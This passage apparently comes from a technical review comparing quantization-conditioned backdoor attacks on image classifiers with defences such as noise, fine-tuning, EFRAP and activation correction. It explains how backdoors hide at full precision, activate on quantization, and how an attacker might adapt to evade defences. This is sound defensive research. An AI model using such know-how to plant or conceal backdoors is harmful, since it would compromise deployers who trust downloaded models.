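Ma and colleagues reasoned that because the second stage of their attack changes the weights only slightly, another slight change might undo its effect. Adding noise also suits the inexperienced users they have in mind, because it requires no images or training. They added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the weights of a compromised ResNet50 and a compromised VGG16, both trained on CIFAR-10. They then converted the models to int8 with PyTorch Mobile and repeated the test with increasingly strong noise.

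The attack success rate fell, rose and fell again:

- With weak noise, it dropped while clean accuracy hardly changed. Almost every integer that changed moved by just one, so a 54 became a 53 or a 55. The full-precision model still ignored the trigger.
- With stronger noise, it climbed back. The full-precision model had begun to respond to the trigger too, and quantization passed the backdoor on.
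- With stronger noise still, it fell together with clean accuracy, because the noise was now damaging the whole network.

The first drop fits Li and colleagues' finding that flipping the rounding of the 10% of weights with the largest rounding errors nearly eliminated the same backdoor. Noise also mostly changes the rounding of weights with large rounding errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of a tenth of a step, a weight at 5.0 steps will almost certainly still round to 5, but a weight at 5.4 has about a 16% chance of rounding to 6. If the weights are spread evenly between integers, noise of this size changes the rounding of about 8% of them.

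Ma and colleagues attribute the rebound to noise cancelling the second stage of training, which hides the backdoor. Random noise could overwhelm the effect of that training, though it can't reverse the changes weight by weight. Those changes are limited to half a quantization step per weight, whereas the backdoor itself came from ordinary training and can probably survive larger disturbances.

Hong and colleagues had already tested noise against their own backdoor in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. They matched the size of the noise to the changes that 8-bit or 4-bit quantization makes to the weights. Averaged over ten runs, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time after quantization.

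| | Ma and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Two-stage | Joint training |
| Bit widths the attacker prepared for | 8 | Several, such as 8, 7, 6 and 5 |
| Noise | A range of strengths | Matched to the rounding error |
| Networks | ResNet50 and VGG16 | ResNet18 |
| Backdoor after noise and quantization | Falls, rises, then falls with accuracy | About 99% |

### Choosing a noise level without the trigger

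Ma and colleagues recommend noise as a practical precaution, but they don't explain how a user should choose its strength. They could see which strength gave the lowest attack success rate because they had the trigger, which a deployer doesn't have. A deployer can measure only clean accuracy, which stays almost flat while the attack success rate drops and then rebounds. Someone who increased the noise until accuracy began to fall could easily choose a strength at which the attack success rate has already rebounded.

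A fixed rule, such as adding noise equal to a certain fraction of a quantization step, would make the search unnecessary. It would work only if the low point fell at about the same noise level for every model, and two networks from one attack are too few to establish that. Too much noise could also activate the backdoor in a model run at full precision or in float16, where it would otherwise have stayed dormant.

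### A possible reconciliation

Neither paper discusses the other's result, so the explanations here are inferences. The strength of the noise is probably not the main difference at 8 bits. If Hong and colleagues matched the noise's standard deviation to that of the rounding error, it was about 0.29 of a quantization step. Noise of that size would change roughly 23% of the integers, nearly all by one, which resembles the weak noise that worked for Ma and colleagues.

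A more promising explanation is the number of bit widths each attack targets. The two-stage attack preserves one exact set of integers, and its training does nothing to make the backdoor work with a different set. Hong and colleagues trained their backdoor to work with the rounding errors of several widths, so it may also work when some integers shift by one.

Li and colleagues' tests of OCS, a quantizer that splits channels with unusually large weights, offer some support. On CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, OCS reduced the success rate of the two-stage attack to 2.4% and that of Tian and colleagues' joint attack to 1.2%, but left Hong and colleagues' attack at 99.1%. Tian and colleagues also use joint training but prepare for only one width, which suggests that the number of widths explains the difference, not joint training itself. The pattern does not hold on Tiny ImageNet, where the success rate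 was 1.0% for the two-stage attack, 59.7% for Tian and colleagues' attack and 50.8% for Hong and colleagues' attack.

Another result from Hong and colleagues counts against the explanation. They applied the same noise treatment to the model they had trained to lose accuracy when quantized, and its accuracy recovered from about 10% to 92% at 8 bits but stayed at 13% at 4 bits. The attacker had also trained this model for four different bit widths, so training for several widths doesn't protect every attack from noise.

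Noise might even activate the joint-training backdoor. Hong and colleagues suspect that their attacks leave the model in an unstable region, where small changes to the weights can alter its behaviour. If the backdoor's inactivity depends on precise weight values, random changes could activate it just as rounding does. The rebound in the two-stage attack shows that noise can activate a backdoor in a full-precision model.

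An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. It would need three compromised ResNet18 models with the same trigger: one from the two-stage attack, one from joint training for 8 bits only, and one from joint training for several bit widths. Researchers would add noise in small increments and measure the attack success rate before and after quantization, along with the share of integers that changed. If the backdoor survived weak noise only in the model trained for several widths, the number of widths would be the likely cause. If it survived in both jointly trained models, joint training would be the cause. If the trigger began to work before quantization, the noise would be activating the backdoor.

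### Fine-tuning the whole model

Fine-tuning continues a network's training, usually for a short time and on a small set of images. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of their backdoored ResNet18 on a small part of the training data before quantizing the network. The attack success rate was then 11.0% at 8 bits and 10.3% at 4 bits, close to chance. They concluded that, of the remedies they tried, only retraining worked consistently.

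That conclusion doesn't extend to the two-stage attack. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet18 models on 5% of the training images, with correct labels, and then quantized them. The table shows the attack success rates after quantization.

| Dataset | Bits | Tian and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 1.7% | 3.1% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 8.3% | 4.0% | 98.6% |
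| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 6.0% | 8.9% | 97.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4 | 94.4% | 5.1% | 95.5% |

Fine-tuning had almost no effect on the two-stage backdoor in any setting. It also lowered 8-bit accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by four to six points.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, suggest that fine-tuning barely moves the weights that carry the backdoor because the released model already classifies clean images well, so there is little error to correct. This is plausible for the two-stage attack, where the backdoor persists as long as the integers stay the same. It doesn't explain why the joint-training backdoors usually disappear, since those models also fit clean images well.

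More elaborate retraining worked better against the two-stage attack, but not reliably. FT-SAM, which fine-tunes a network towards weights where small changes have less effect, reduced the attack's success rate in the 8-bit model to 6.5% on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by about three points. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate stayed at 96.8%. Neural attention distillation, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the network as a teacher, reduced the success rate to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 but cut accuracy from 85.2% to 39.7%.

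Hong and colleagues object that retraining of any kind requires training data and computing power, and that a user who has both could train a low-precision model from scratch instead of downloading one. Ma and colleagues set retraining aside because their typical user lacks the resources and expertise.

Fine-tuning takes much less data and computing power than full training, which the objection overlooks. Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 labelled images, which may be enough to adjust a good model but not to build one. Many companies with a few thousand labelled images and one graphics card still have good reason to start from someone else's network. The objection is stronger for very large models and for users who can't program. For everyone else, the bigger problem is that fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place, and they can't tell whether it has without the trigger.

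### Retraining only the last layer

Many users retrain only the final layer of a downloaded network so that it can recognise new classes. This is called transfer learning, and it leaves most of the attacker's weights unchanged. Hong and colleagues tested it on ResNets compromised on Tiny ImageNet. They retrained only the last layer, using a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images.

The new classifier put 70% of test images with the trigger into the class "bird". An unbiased classifier would put about 10% there in a balanced ten-class test. The attacker had targeted class 0 in the original task, and "bird" is class 2 in the new one, so the backdoor survived but with a different target. The frozen layers probably still produce an unusual signal in response to the trigger, which the new layer happens to classify as "bird". An attacker who doesn't know the new task couldn't predict the class, but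 could find it by showing the device a few triggered images. Hong and colleagues don't report how often the classifier chose "bird" for images without the trigger, so some of the 70% may reflect a general bias.

Their accuracy-destroying attack survived retraining more clearly. The retrained classifier was about 74% accurate at full precision but 20% to 24% accurate after quantization. A classifier retrained from a clean network was still 71% accurate even at 4 bits.

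### Learning a different way to round

The defence in *Nearest is Not Dearest* is called EFRAP, for "error-guided flipped rounding with activation preservation". It replaces nearest rounding with a choice, for each weight, between the integer above and the integer below. Testing every combination would be impossible, so Li and colleagues give each weight a temporary value C between 0 (round down) and 1 (round up), and adjust these values by training. The loss has three parts:

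loss = L_flip + λ_A · L_match + λ_P · L_decide

L_flip = Σ E · D(C, 1 − R)

L_match = Σ (Wx − Q(W)x)²

L_decide = Σ [1 − 4(C − ½)²]

In the first part, R is 1 if nearest rounding goes up and 0 if it goes down, E is the size of the rounding error, and D is the cross-entropy between C and the opposite choice. A weight at 5.4 steps would normally round to 5, so this part pushes it towards 6. It pushes a weight at 5.05 steps only an eighth as hard, because that weight's error is an eighth as large.

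The second part protects accuracy. In it, x is the input to a layer, W its original weights and Q(W) its rounded weights, so the sum measures how much rounding changes the layer's output. The third part is zero only when C is exactly 0 or 1, which pushes C towards one of those values. The constants λ_A and λ_P are both 1, and the results change little with other values.

EFRAP processes one layer at a time and needs no labels. Li and colleagues gave it 1% of the training images (500 for CIFAR-10), about as many as ordinary calibration uses. Processing a ResNet18 for Tiny ImageNet took about seven minutes on one graphics card.

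A deployer might be able to use EFRAP with an ordinary converter by first setting each full-precision weight to the exact value represented by the integer EFRAP chose for it. Nearest rounding would then keep that integer as long as the scale didn't change. Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Correcting activations layer by layer

The defence in the second 2024 paper works after quantization. To find the neurons that matter most to the backdoor, Li and colleagues first took a ResNet18 compromised by the two-stage attack, removed neurons one at a time from a random sample of 1,000, and measured how much each removal weakened the response to the trigger. The outputs of the most important neurons shifted noticeably when the model was quantized, while those of the least important neurons hardly changed. The shift was largest for triggered images but also visible for clean ones, so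 a defender can detect and correct it without the trigger.

The correction adjusts the quantized model's weights in each layer until the layer's output matches that of the full-precision model. The full-precision model is safe to copy because the attacker made its backdoor dormant, so the defender doesn't have to check that the images used for the correction are clean. In one test, correction became steadier when some or all of the images contained the trigger, since the full-precision model responded to them correctly.

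A second component approximates that benefit when the defender has only clean images. Batch-normalisation layers, found in many networks, store the average and spread of the activations seen in training. The attacker trained on both triggered and clean images, so these stored values retain a little information about both. The defence makes tiny changes to each layer's inputs to bring their statistics closer to the stored ones. Against the two-stage attack on CIFAR-10, correction alone reduced the 8-bit success rate to 2.18 ± 1.77%. Adding the second component reduced it to 1.64 ± 0.22%, mainly making the results more consistent.

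This method used 5% of the training images, again without labels. Because it runs after quantization, it can be used with any quantizer, whereas EFRAP has to do the rounding itself.

### Results against the three attacks

Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate for a quantized ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Bits | No defence | EFRAP | Activation correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
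| Tian and colleagues | 8 | 88.6%, 99.9% | 91.5%, 1.1% | 91.4%, 0.6% |
| Hong and colleagues | 8 | 91.7%, 99.2% | 93.3%, 1.0% | 93.3%, 0.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | 8 | 85.2%, 99.1% | 86.5%, 2.4% | 85.8%, 1.6% |
| Tian and colleagues | 4 | 90.3%, 99.5% | 90.9%, 2.8% | 92.7%, 0.7% |
| Hong and colleagues | 4 | 88.6%, 100.0% | 92.7%, 2.1% | 92.7%, 1.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 4 | 81.3%, 96.7% | 85.2%, 2.3% | 84.7%, 1.6% |

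On Tiny ImageNet, attack success rates fell to between 0.5% and 4.3% with EFRAP and between 0.4% and 2.1% with activation correction. Both defences also worked on other convolutional networks at 4 bits, and activation correction worked on two vision transformers.

Accuracy rose in all 12 ResNet18 settings for both methods, by up to 10.7 points. The EFRAP paper suggests that removing the backdoor frees some of the quantized network's limited capacity. A simpler explanation is that earlier researchers developed output matching to reduce the damage from rounding, so it should improve accuracy with or without a backdoor. The largest gains came at 4 bits, where rounding does the most damage. The activation-correction paper also reports a negligible effect on the accuracy of clean models.

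Output matching may also account for much of EFRAP's success against the backdoor. At 4 bits, adding it to the flipping objective lowered the two-stage attack's success rate from 5.7% to 1.7%, and the second paper shows that matching can remove the backdoor without deliberate flipping. EFRAP changes only the direction of rounding, while the second paper's method retrains the weights, but both make the quantized model behave more like a version of itself in which the trigger has no effect.

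The second paper is not an independent check on the first. The two papers share their first two authors, and their results without a defense match to two decimal places in every ResNet18 setting, so the researchers evidently used the same compromised models.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Each paper also tests an attack adapted to its own defence. The attack on EFRAP was the backdoor trained to survive complete flipping, and EFRAP still removed it. To test activation correction, Li and colleagues added a term to the attacker's loss that keeps each layer's output similar before and after quantization, which leaves the defence less to correct. That attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 1.7% of the time after correction, which lowered accuracy by about one point.

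These tests are encouraging but limited, because defenders designed both attacks. An attacker could simulate the defence during training, just as the original attackers simulated quantization. To evade EFRAP, the attacker would need to prepare for the weights it tends to flip. Activation correction looks harder to evade, because the attacker would need differences that appear when the trigger is present but almost vanish on the images and adjusted inputs the defender uses.

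QURA, a 2025 attack carried out by malicious quantization software, avoids EFRAP because the attacker chooses how the weights are rounded. The deployer's full-precision model has no backdoor in this case, so quantizing it again with trusted software would produce a clean model. Activation correction could in principle also repair the compromised int8 model, using the full-precision model as its reference.
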